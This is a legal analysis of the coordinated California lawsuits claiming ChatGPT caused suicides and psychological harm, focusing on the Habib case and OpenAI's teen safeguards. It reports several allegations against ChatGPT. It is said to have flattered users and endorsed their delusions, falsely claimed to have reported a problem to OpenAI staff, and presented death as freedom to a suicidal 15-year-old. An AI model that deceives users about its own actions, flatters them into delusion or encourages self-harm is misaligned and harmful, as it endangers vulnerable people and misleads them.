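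Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, used ChatGPT to plan a nature sanctuary with his wife, Kate Fox, who is now suing OpenAI. ChatGPT allegedly adopted the persona of a sentient being and endorsed his theories about the cosmos. He quit using it, had a breakdown and went into hospital, then started using it again and gave up therapy. A friend helped him to stop a second time. He died soon after a behavioural health centre assessed him and released him within hours. OpenAI will probably point out that the centre released him and that he had stopped using ChatGPT.

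The other three plaintiffs survived:

- Jacob Irwin, 30, of Wisconsin, developed a theory of faster-than-light travel that ChatGPT praised as groundbreaking. He lost his job and needed inpatient treatment for mania and psychosis.
- Hannah Madden, 32, of North Carolina, began with writing and translation and moved on to spiritual questions. ChatGPT allegedly told her that she was a cosmic being, encouraged her to leave her job and waved away her debts. She ended up facing bankruptcy and eviction.
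- Allan Brooks, 48, of Ontario, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling him the truth about his supposed mathematical discovery, and it reassured him every time. It also claimed to have reported the problem to OpenAI's staff, which it had no means of doing.

Brooks has evidence that the others lack. When he wrote to OpenAI, a support agent eventually replied that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". A jury would remember that reply, though one agent's email isn't a finding by the company.

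The survivors can also testify, and in their cases OpenAI can't argue that a suicide broke the chain of causation. But they complain almost entirely about false things ChatGPT told them, and courts have been reluctant to treat false statements as defective products.

### The petition

Marquez-Garrett sent the petition to the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge decides the issues the suits share, such as whether the claims are legally valid and which documents OpenAI has to hand over. Each suit keeps its own plaintiff, evidence and damages, and can have its own trial, whereas a class action would merge the suits.

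The petition argued that differences between the cases don't matter much as long as they share the main questions. Its best precedent was *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), which involved about 600 suits over breast implants. A trial judge had refused to coordinate them because the implants, manufacturers, warnings and injuries all varied. The appeals court reversed and said the coordinating judge could separate out any truly unusual case. The ChatGPT cases looked much more alike. All eight involved the same group of defendants, the same chatbot and GPT-4o, and the harm in each case occurred in or after April 2025.

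The lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases would require sworn testimony from at least 20 company witnesses, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses, along with terabytes of electronic records. Without coordination, OpenAI's engineers and managers might have had to give the same evidence eight times. The estimate for lay witnesses looks low because it allows about three for each plaintiff, and OpenAI will want to question relatives, friends, employers and doctors about what else was happening in that person's life.

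The lawyers had an interest in making the cases look as similar as possible, and they overstated the similarity. They wrote in their memorandum, which is in the Superior Court of California file, that the only appreciable differences were that five cases involved deaths, two involved minors, and four relied on a breach of criminal law. But the cases also involved people as different as a depressed 17-year-old and a middle-aged man who thought he had broken modern encryption. The memorandum also lists wrongful death claims for Madden and Irwin, who are alive, and gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The law professor Eugene Volokh posted it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and warned that it was a partisan presentation.

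OpenAI filed a brief supporting coordination. Defendants don't usually back the people suing them, but OpenAI had good reasons to. One judge would decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whereas eight judges might have reached different conclusions, and a single loss would have been enough for OpenAI to face a trial. Coordination also takes time, and OpenAI had already asked for the cases to stop. Murphy cancelled the hearing on that request because his order had made it unnecessary.

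The opposition came from other plaintiffs, the Raines and First County Bank, both represented by Edelson. The bank is the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The order doesn't record the plaintiffs' reasons. The Raines had sued first and already had OpenAI's answer, so they probably didn't want to lose their lead or share control with lawyers whose cases were less developed. Adams's estate has a further reason to want a separate path. She wasn't the person using ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't accuse her of misuse or hold her to its terms of use.

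Marquez-Garrett's side had more to gain. The two organisations told the council that they were investigating dozens of other possible claims, and a small firm can't take testimony from the same 20 company witnesses for each new client. The memorandum also argued that large groups of injury cases almost never settle until a court has brought them together. That applies to OpenAI as much as to the families, and may be another reason the company agreed.

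### Murphy's order and the disputed count

In December, the Judicial Council assigned Judge Stephen Murphy to decide on the petition, according to Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. He heard arguments on 30 January and granted the petition on 3 February. He found the cases complex, recommended San Francisco as the venue and told the parties to keep negotiating over any evidence they had already requested from each other.

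His order covered twelve cases. Eight came from the petition, and four more had given notice since the new year: First County Bank, *Gray* from Los Angeles, *DeCruise* from San Diego and *Jacquez* from Alameda County. Marquez-Garrett had proposed the name "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the court called the proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The families might prefer the court's name, though it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

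Early reports give different totals. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), written after the hearing and before the order, counts 13. The thirteenth was probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the petitioners had listed in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court. Murphy left it out because he had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice, and said they could raise it with the next judge. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) refers to an "initial batch" of 10 in March. Murphy's list doesn't explain that number, and the order is the better source.

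MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) has the right total but describes all twelve as wrongful death suits, although Irwin, Madden and Brooks are suing over their own injuries.

### From twelve to thirty-three

| Date | Number of suits | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | 8 | Marquez-Garrett petitions for the seven November suits and Raine |
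| 3 February 2026 | 12 | Murphy includes four later suits |
| 24 July 2026 | About 24 | Plaintiffs file more suits in spring and summer, including Carrier |
| 14 October 2026 | 4 more filed | Gates, Works, Hill and Habib sue in San Francisco |
| 1 December 2026 | 33 | All are before Judge Ethan Schulman |

*Carrier v. OpenAI* is the best known of the summer suits. Tech Justice Law filed it in June with Susman Godfrey, a large trial firm that also represents the New York Times in its copyright case against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* appears to describe the same case, a Canadian mother's suit over her daughter's death. Susman Godfrey's involvement suggests that well-funded commercial lawyers now think these claims are worth the expense. The firm has also spent years arguing with OpenAI about stored conversations, although court orders usually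 restrict what its lawyers can use from one case in another.

Paul Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, had sued on 6 May. Tech Observer reports that he alleges OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025. His allegation could matter to other plaintiffs because a message addressed to the company might show that an employee knew a user was in danger, if Hebert can prove that somebody received it. The safety scores in Adam Raine's case don't show that any employee knew he was in danger.

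Other plaintiffs have widened the list of people and companies they blame. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) names ten unidentified OpenAI employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants, as the Raines' suit did. Its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for a 34-year-old Californian, describes Microsoft's money as critical to ChatGPT, beginning with $1 billion in 2019. Funding a company doesn't normally make an investor liable for its products. Garcia overcame that obstacle with Google by alleging that it had also contributed technology and knew of the danger. The plaintiffs will need similar allegations against Microsoft.

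By summer, Microsoft was a defendant in some of the coordinated suits. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court on 24 July to expect the total to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. The total was still well below 50 in December, though that count excludes suits that had not yet joined the proceeding.

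Schulman, who took over from Murphy, spent part of the summer organising the lawyers. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers, a lawyer to liaise with the court, and a steering committee of six. These lawyers make most of the shared decisions, such as whom to question and which arguments to put first, and everyone else's clients depend on them. Schulman told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate. He had some reason to worry about cooperation after Edelson's opposition in January.

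#### Whose cases they are

Marquez-Garrett brought only some of the 33 suits, although the profile could easily suggest otherwise. Their firm brought seven of the first twelve and Edelson brought two. Tech Justice Law has since become the more prolific partner. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Tech Justice Law and various co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before October and added four on 14 October. If all sixteen have joined the proceeding, they make up about half of it.

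Tech Justice Law (2026) announced only three new suits that week, for Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. James Gates, the fourth plaintiff on Bernard and Hendrix's list, sued in the same court on the same day. It is less clear how many of the later suits involve Marquez-Garrett's firm, since Tech Justice Law now works with several other firms.

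The plaintiffs have also become more varied. In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) described a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Other people are suing OpenAI in California over medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* concerns a man who says he put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* concerns a woman whose parents blame the chatbot for a plan to reduce her medication. These medical claims don't depend on attachment or flattery, so they would fit awkwardly beside the suicide cases, even though both raise the question of what kind of thing ChatGPT is.

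### Product or service

OpenAI has answered that question in court filings by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If Schulman accepts that argument, the strict liability claims fail in all 33 suits. The families reply that they are complaining about design choices, which Bergman describes as decisions to put "emotional intimacy over safety".

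When a transaction includes both an object and a service, California courts ask which one the customer mainly wanted. In *Ferrari v. Grand Canyon Dories* (1995), a woman hurt her head on the metal frame of a raft during a river trip. The court refused to hold the rafting company strictly liable because she had paid for the trip and the raft was just part of it. OpenAI can argue that its users want answers and that the software is only the means of providing them. But the river trip included a human guide, whereas ChatGPT's software produces everything the user receives.

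The families can also cite *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), in which a laptop battery from an outside seller exploded. Amazon said that it only provided a service to the seller. A California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable anyway, because it stood between the maker and the buyer and could press for safer goods. That reasoning applies to OpenAI, which controls ChatGPT more completely than Amazon controls an outside seller's battery. However, *Bolger* doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, because nobody in that case doubted that the battery was one.

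The plaintiffs' wording is not entirely consistent. In the complaint for Brooks, Tech Justice Law (2025) calls GPT-4o a "defective product" and, in the same sentence, refers to the ChatGPT Plus "subscription service". OpenAI may well quote this, but it shouldn't count for much, because a car leased by monthly subscription can still have defective brakes.

Schulman could also take the features one at a time, as the federal judge did for social media. Memory or the lack of an age check would probably qualify as part of a product. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because OpenAI produces it through training but users encounter it only in ChatGPT's text. This approach would affect the plaintiffs differently. The Lacey case centres on a missing safeguard, and the Enneking and Shamblin suits involve false statements about human help. Madden and Brooks object mainly to what ChatGPT told them about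 the universe and mathematics, which is closer to the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*.

Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, thinks all these suits raise the same question. Courts have to decide whether AI models are "more like libraries", Feldman told the Daily Journal for its report on a business owner who is suing over faulty legal guidance. The comparison helps OpenAI, because people don't sue libraries over bad books. It fits the medical and legal claims better than the suicide cases, because a library doesn't remember what a reader confided last week or tell him that he need not answer his parents.

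If the families lost on this point, they would still have their negligence claims, but they would find it harder to use the safety changes OpenAI has made since the deaths as evidence. The dispute seemed to be still open on 1 December, when the Focal described it as a central question. It isn't clear when Schulman will rule or when a jury will hear the first case. In the Los Angeles social media cases, more than two years passed between Judge Kuhl's ruling on the same question and the first trial.

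### Section 230

Section 230 would help OpenAI more, because it could defeat the negligence claims as well. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. So OpenAI loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for what ChatGPT writes.

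The leading case on shared responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flatmate-finding website made its users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, then used the answers to filter listings. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the site had helped to develop that content and had no immunity for it. The site kept its immunity for what users typed into an open comments box. ChatGPT's replies look much more like the first kind of content, because nobody outside OpenAI wrote the messages that Shamblin received on his last night.

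The plaintiffs in the November suits complain about replies that ChatGPT composed. OpenAI could argue that other people supplied the material for those replies, since it trained the model on their writing and the user's prompts steer each reply. But a newspaper is responsible for its articles even though its reporters also learn from other people's writing and respond to what sources say. OpenAI would have a better case if ChatGPT had searched the web and repeated a page word for word.

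No appeals court has settled the point. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute doesn't protect an AI system when it generates new text, but his remark from the bench has no legal force. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI, though courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote.

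NBC News reported in November 2025 that OpenAI cited Section 230 in its answer to the Raines. Defendants usually list every defence they might want later, so this doesn't show that OpenAI expects to win on it. In her petition eleven days earlier, Marquez-Garrett predicted that OpenAI would ask the court to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds and did not mention Section 230. The free-speech argument is probably more dangerous for the families because it doesn't depend on who wrote the words.

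### Suits outside the proceeding

OpenAI is also defending a suit over the Soelberg deaths in federal court, which is separate from the San Francisco proceeding because a state court can't coordinate federal cases. Lawyers from Hagens Berman filed it for plaintiffs who include Soelberg's estate, about three weeks after Edelson sued for the estate of Soelberg's mother. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the suit to go ahead (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

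Two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations. Seeborg's rulings don't bind Schulman, but they could influence him if they come first. The two estates are also awkward allies, because a jury might sympathise with Adams and still hold Soelberg responsible for killing her.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General did so in June 2026, under the state's deceptive trade practices law and under common law. On 14 October eight more states sued, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight complaints share lawyers and much of their text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data, which is also the subject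 of a proposed class action in federal court.

The states are suing over what OpenAI told consumers, so unlike the families, they can win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They can also demand changes to the product, and evidence that comes out in their cases may help private plaintiffs. California followed with its own suit on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). That suit concerns how the company develops AI much more than what ChatGPT says to people in distress.

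## Habib v. OpenAI: a death after OpenAI added protections for teenagers

Charbel and Soha Habib sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their son Mathias on 14 October 2026, the same day eight states sued the company. Mathias was 15 and lived in Rabieh, Lebanon. Marquez-Garrett's firm and Tech Justice Law represent the family in San Francisco.

Mathias died on 22 April 2026, a year after Adam Raine and almost eleven months after Amaurie Lacey. Between those deaths and his, OpenAI introduced parental controls, started estimating its users' ages and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Habibs therefore have to explain what was still wrong with ChatGPT after these changes, whereas the earlier families say that OpenAI should have protected teenagers sooner.

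### What the parents allege

Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The San Francisco Focal reports that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. The lawsuit says that ChatGPT then took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence. *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026), the Egyptian newspaper Youm7's account of the complaint, dates the change to January 2026 and lists Nietzsche, Camus and Schopenhauer among the thinkers they discussed.

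Tech Justice Law (2026) said in announcing the suit that ChatGPT led Mathias into these conversations "unprompted". That is only partly right if he brought up Marcus Aurelius himself, though asking about a Stoic emperor doesn't invite ChatGPT to teach despair.

The father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. He also said that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek word for a life that goes well, came up 32 times in three sessions. The count is weak evidence that the conversations affected Mathias, because any discussion of Greek ethics would use both words. The painting he left is better evidence, because he had written on the back that the "flourishing mind" suffers in the presence of other people.

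The most serious allegations concern two later exchanges. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly whether he should end his life. According to Youm7, the reply the family objects to came about six minutes later and presented death as freedom. ChatGPT normally answers within seconds, so there were probably other messages in between. They could include a referral to a crisis line, or show ChatGPT gradually moving toward that reply. According to the suit, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

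On 22 April Mathias told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly helped him. This is probably the family's best evidence, because a 15-year-old making plans for after his death is a clear warning, while OpenAI can defend a discussion of Seneca as education.

#### No known history of mental illness

The family described Mathias as healthy and happy, with no history of mental health problems, in a statement carried by Al Jadeed's *عائلة لبنانية تتقدم بدعوى ضد الشركة المالكة لـ chatgpt بعد وفاة ابنها*. Their lawyers said a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

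If that holds up, OpenAI can't point to earlier risk factors as it did with Adam, and could reuse only its argument about the terms of use. But a clean medical record doesn't rule out distress that nobody noticed, and OpenAI will look for signs of it in nearly three years of chats.

#### Ideas or design

The lawyers' account of this case is mainly about ideas, whereas Amaurie's last chat contained harmful information. Strict liability is harder to establish here because a chatbot's remarks about Camus closely resemble the contents of a book, which courts have refused to treat as a product. The First Amendment also gives philosophy some of its strongest protection.

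The Habibs would do better to focus on what ChatGPT failed to do on 30 March and 22 April, because a court could find that a missing alarm is a design defect without deciding whether Schopenhauer is harmful to teenagers.

The dependence theory shared by the November 2025 suits also fits Mathias less well. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, while Adam used ChatGPT for hours every day. If a few conversations were enough, features that encourage heavy use may have had little to do with Mathias's death.

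### Which model, and what age

The messages of 30 March and 22 April almost certainly came from one of the GPT-5 models, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for ordinary users on 13 February. Only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since the previous August, so if Mathias had a free account, he wasn't using it in January either.

Tech Justice Law nevertheless says the coordinated proceeding that the Habibs expect to join is about GPT-4o's design and deployment. Evidence about one hurried week of testing in May 2024 will do little to help a family whose son was using a later model. They need to know how OpenAI tested that model, especially with teenagers. But if a GPT-5 model did behave as they allege, OpenAI can't tell juries that the danger ended with GPT-4o.

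Mathias's parents say that OpenAI knew how old he was. It might have learned his age from the birth date on his account, from something he wrote, or from its own estimate. A birth date showing that he was 15 should have placed him under the rules for minors automatically, but a remark about his age in one conversation might never have reached the system that decides which rules apply.

The birth date may be unreliable. Mathias was between 11 and 13 years old in 2023, and OpenAI's minimum age is 13. If he opened the account before he was old enough, he may have entered an earlier birth year. OpenAI could use a false date in its defence, but it began estimating ages because it knew it couldn't rely on what children typed. In a related complaint, Bernard and Hendrix report, the states' suits accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without taking proper steps to find out who is a child.

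### What OpenAI changed

#### Parental controls and distress alerts

OpenAI promised parental controls soon after the Raines sued and released them on 29 September 2025. They were available to ChatGPT users worldwide, so a family in Lebanon could have used them. The controls start working once a parent or teenager invites the other to link accounts and the other accepts.

Linking the accounts reduces the teenager's exposure to graphic content, sexual or violent role-play, and extreme beauty ideals. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off Memory or voice, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training, but they can't read the conversations. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

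The alerts add human review for self-harm, addressing the gap the Raine case exposed. A small trained team examines possible signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's chats and contacts the parents by email, text message or phone notification if it is worried. OpenAI said it would sometimes raise a false alarm but preferred that to staying silent.

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested the controls that October. He got around them in about five minutes, and an alert about his test account's messages took roughly 24 hours to arrive. One person's test can't show how often the controls fail, and OpenAI may have sped up its alerts since. With the same delay, an alert about Mathias's messages of 30 March would still have reached his parents three weeks before he died, but one about his messages of 22 April might have come too late.

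The bigger weakness is that parents have to set the system up. The Focal quotes Charbel Habib as saying of his family and ChatGPT, "We were not worried." Parents who link accounts are probably more watchful, so the alerts may not reach many of the families that need them most.

The Florida Attorney General overstated the opposite case in June 2026 by alleging that minors used ChatGPT with "no parental oversight". Parents had been able to link accounts for about eight months by then. It would be fairer to say that oversight was optional and that OpenAI left parents to find out about it themselves.

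#### Age prediction and the rules for under-18s

On 16 September 2025, the day Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate, Altman announced stricter rules for teenagers. OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even for creative writing. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and if it couldn't and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. In December OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of their other interests and encourage them to seek support from people offline.

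These rules only help if ChatGPT identifies the user as a minor. On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began introducing software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes. If the result is uncertain, the account is supposed to get the stricter version. The software was due in the European Union a few weeks later, but that delay did not apply to Lebanon.

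The software's mistakes tend to come to light only when it treats an adult as a child. The adult will notice the restrictions and can remove them by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document. A child whom it treats as an adult goes without the protections, but has no reason to complain and may not know. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the software had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. That figure may not apply to the version running that spring, but it is the best available indication of how many children the software could miss.

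Even a correct age estimate doesn't identify a child's parents. Without a linked parent account, OpenAI may have nobody to contact except the police, and in September 2025 it was still working out when to involve them. It is harder to find the right emergency service for a teenager in Lebanon than for one in California. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was adapting its crisis resources to local conditions in the United States and Europe first.

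A rule against discussing suicide is also difficult to apply to philosophy. Camus opened a famous essay with the subject, and a pupil writing about Seneca can hardly avoid his death. If ChatGPT refused all such questions, it would fail many students who are in no danger. OpenAI can fairly say that deciding which questions to answer calls for judgement. But Mathias allegedly asked whether he himself should die, which is different from asking whether Seneca was right.

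In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, and a Stanford lab tested ChatGPT and three rivals by posing as troubled teenagers. The chatbots did reasonably well when someone explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, but they often missed warning signs spread across a longer conversation. The test came before age prediction, so it can't show how ChatGPT would have treated Mathias in March.

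#### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice. It first replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced a second withdrawal, which took effect in ChatGPT on 13 February, though some business customers kept limited access for a few more weeks. Reporting on the DeCruise suit six days after the model left ChatGPT, Farivar (2026), in *Lawsuit*, described it as "recently deprecated".

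Withdrawing GPT-4o did not depend on a parent or an estimate of anyone's age, because OpenAI removed the model from the menu. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered what people had liked about it. It did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure, so the plaintiffs can't treat the decision as an admission.

OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 is more useful to the plaintiffs. The company brought the model back partly because customers felt attached to it, and attachment is the harm the suits describe. It kept the model available after the Raines sued later that month. OpenAI can answer that the customers were mostly adults asking for a product they liked.

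#### Changes after Mathias's death

In May 2026 OpenAI announced the changes for conversations in which a risk emerges gradually. That pattern closely matches the Habibs' account of a boy who moved from schoolwork to Stoicism to suicidal questions over several months. The company may have been working on the changes well before he died, and it is unclear whether they would have changed the chatbot's answer on 30 March. The announcement suggests that OpenAI knew by May that its earlier safeguards could miss gradual risks.

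### Did the protections fail, or did they never apply?

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safeguards came late and remain inadequate. The criticism about lateness is strong for Adam and Amaurie, who died before any of the teenage protections existed. It is weaker for Mathias, since the main protections were in place by the time he asked his question in March. His parents have to rely on the criticism that the safeguards are inadequate, and its strength depends on how OpenAI had classified his account.

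| Status of Mathias's account | What should have happened | Where the family's case would be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as a minor's and linked to a parent's | Stricter replies, human review and an alert to the parent | OpenAI's system failed even though the family had done everything the company asked |
| Treated as a minor's but not linked | Stricter replies, with no parent's contact details for an alert | ChatGPT broke its own rules for teenagers, and the alert depended on a setting that many parents don't know about |
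| Treated as an adult's | The ordinary safeguards against self-harm | OpenAI misjudged his age, or had not yet checked it, despite years of schoolwork |

The second or third row is more likely than the first, because his parents had no worries about ChatGPT and have not described receiving any alert. OpenAI's records should quickly show which row is correct. The third row is the company's best defence if Mathias had entered a false birth date, although its ordinary safeguards were also supposed to respond to a suicidal adult.

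OpenAI has said that its guardrails are not foolproof and that it keeps improving them. Both statements are reasonable in general, and negligence law doesn't require perfection, but they would explain a missed hint better than a missed direct question. If the log is as the family describes it, ChatGPT received two clear warnings 23 days apart, and a jury may reasonably ask why neither led to anything.

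### OpenAI's response and the law it faces

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a detailed answer to the Habibs' allegations. The company has argued in the coordinated proceeding that ChatGPT is a service, and that argument would also apply to the Habibs' strict liability claim.

OpenAI could also argue that the case belongs in Lebanon, where Mathias lived and the witnesses who knew him are. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), California's Supreme Court upheld an order that put suits over Californian heart valves on hold so that families from Norway and Sweden could sue at home. That precedent is a risk for foreign plaintiffs. But OpenAI's terms send users' disputes to courts in San Francisco, and the documents about ChatGPT's design are mostly there too, so objecting to the location would be awkward for the company.

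The date of Mathias's death may give his parents a legal argument that the Raines and Lacey lack. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of "companion chatbots" to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users to crisis services. If the law applies, the Habibs could use a breach to establish negligence per se. They would not have to show that OpenAI "deliberately" encouraged a suicide, which is the main difficulty with relying on the Penal Code. OpenAI would probably reply that a general assistant is not a companion and that the law doesn't protect users in Lebanon. Both objections are serious, but ChatGPT arguably fits the law's definition, which covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations.

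The father's comments also support a failure-to-warn claim. "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," he told the Focal. By 2026 OpenAI had discussed the risk in public posts, and American newspapers had covered the lawsuits for months. OpenAI may argue this was enough warning. A family in Rabieh could easily have missed all of it, but a notice in the app would have reached them.

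### Later improvements as evidence

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from proving negligence or other culpable conduct with evidence of safety measures that a company adopted after an injury. The rule is meant to avoid punishing companies for making their products safer.

The rule does not apply to strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man hurt in the crash of an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminium gearbox, and the jury heard that the manufacturer had later switched to iron. California's Supreme Court approved the use of this evidence, reasoning that a company selling thousands of vehicles would not keep a dangerous part just to deprive one plaintiff of evidence, because that would lead to more injuries and lawsuits. Ten years later, in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing*, the court extended this reasoning to warnings that a company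 adds after an accident.

The ban in negligence cases also has exceptions. A plaintiff can offer evidence of a later improvement for another purpose, such as contradicting a company witness who testifies that no safer design was possible. The judge can still exclude the evidence if it would prejudice the jury more than it would help. If the jury is deciding both kinds of claim, the judge can give jurors the difficult instruction to consider the improvement for strict liability but ignore it for negligence.

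OpenAI added every teenage protection described here after the deaths in the Raine and Lacey cases. The Raines and Lacey can use parental controls and age prediction to show that a safer ChatGPT was feasible, but mainly under strict liability, so they could lose much of this evidence if Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a service.

The Habibs are in a better position because Section 1151 covers only measures taken after the event. It does not stop them from using the protections of September 2025 to February 2026 to prove negligence. They can argue that OpenAI knew teenagers were at risk, had promised specific safeguards and did not make them work. In their case, only the changes of May 2026 came after the event. OpenAI can use the same history to show that it was taking care, and a jury might well give it some credit for that.

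Representing both Lacey and the Habibs creates a difficulty for Marquez-Garrett's firm. It helps Lacey's case to argue that OpenAI's later protections would have saved a teenager, but in the Habibs' case the firm says those protections were not good enough to save one. OpenAI will probably quote each argument against the other. The two are compatible if parental alerts work when they are sent, and if Mathias's parents never got one because OpenAI had made alerts depend on a linked account or a correct guess about his age.

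## What the chat logs can prove

Mathias's parents need OpenAI's records to find out whether ChatGPT ever treated him as a minor, and the other families are in a similar position. Relatives can often recover what ChatGPT wrote, but only the company can show what its safety software flagged and whether anyone reviewed it. Neither kind of record proves by itself that ChatGPT caused a death.

### From a phone to a courtroom

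In both the Raine and Lacey cases, a relative found the conversations after the death. If the account is still signed in on a phone or laptop, the family can export its history. The export includes the time of each message and usually the model that produced it, but not conversations the user deleted or OpenAI's internal safety records.

Lawyers have to request OpenAI's records in discovery, and a thorough request would cover deleted chats, saved memories, the age on the account, scores from the safety software and notes by any employee who reviewed the account. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) suggests that such notes can exist. In that case, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, and a human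 reviewer restored it the next day. A similar record about a suicidal user could prove that an employee knew of the danger.

Deleted chats are the easiest to lose. OpenAI no longer has to keep them for the New York Times's copyright case, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* (2025). A family that learns about the ChatGPT conversations two months after a death may therefore be too late to save the deleted ones.

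The copyright case also produced a collection of chat logs, but it is of little use to the families. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI removed the details that identified users, and the collection excludes deleted and temporary chats.

A family's lawyer should therefore first write to OpenAI to demand that it preserve the account. If the company destroyed a log after it had reason to expect a lawsuit, a judge could penalise it and a jury could infer that the log was unfavourable. The family couldn't sue separately over the loss, because California's Supreme Court ruled in *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998) that one party to a case can't sue another for destroying evidence. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit would probably bring no penalty.

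To use a chat log at trial, a lawyer first has to show that it is authentic. California requires little proof of this, and matching copies from the phone and from OpenAI would normally be enough. OpenAI would struggle to claim that its own copy is forged, so it is more likely to argue that parts are missing or that someone else was typing.

The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements made outside court if they are offered to prove that what they say is true. It shouldn't keep out ChatGPT's replies, because the families offer them only to show what ChatGPT wrote to a suicidal person. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a red-light camera case, California's Supreme Court also reasoned that the state's evidence law doesn't treat a machine as capable of making a statement.

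The hearsay rule favours OpenAI on the dead person's own messages. Section 1227 of the Evidence Code lets a defendant in a wrongful death suit use those messages against the family without facing a hearsay objection. The family needs an exception, usually the one for statements about what a person was feeling or planning. Adam Raine's parents could therefore use a message about how he felt that night, but they couldn't use a message about what a friend had done the week before to prove that the friend did it. OpenAI could use his claim that people ignored his requests for help as evidence that they had.

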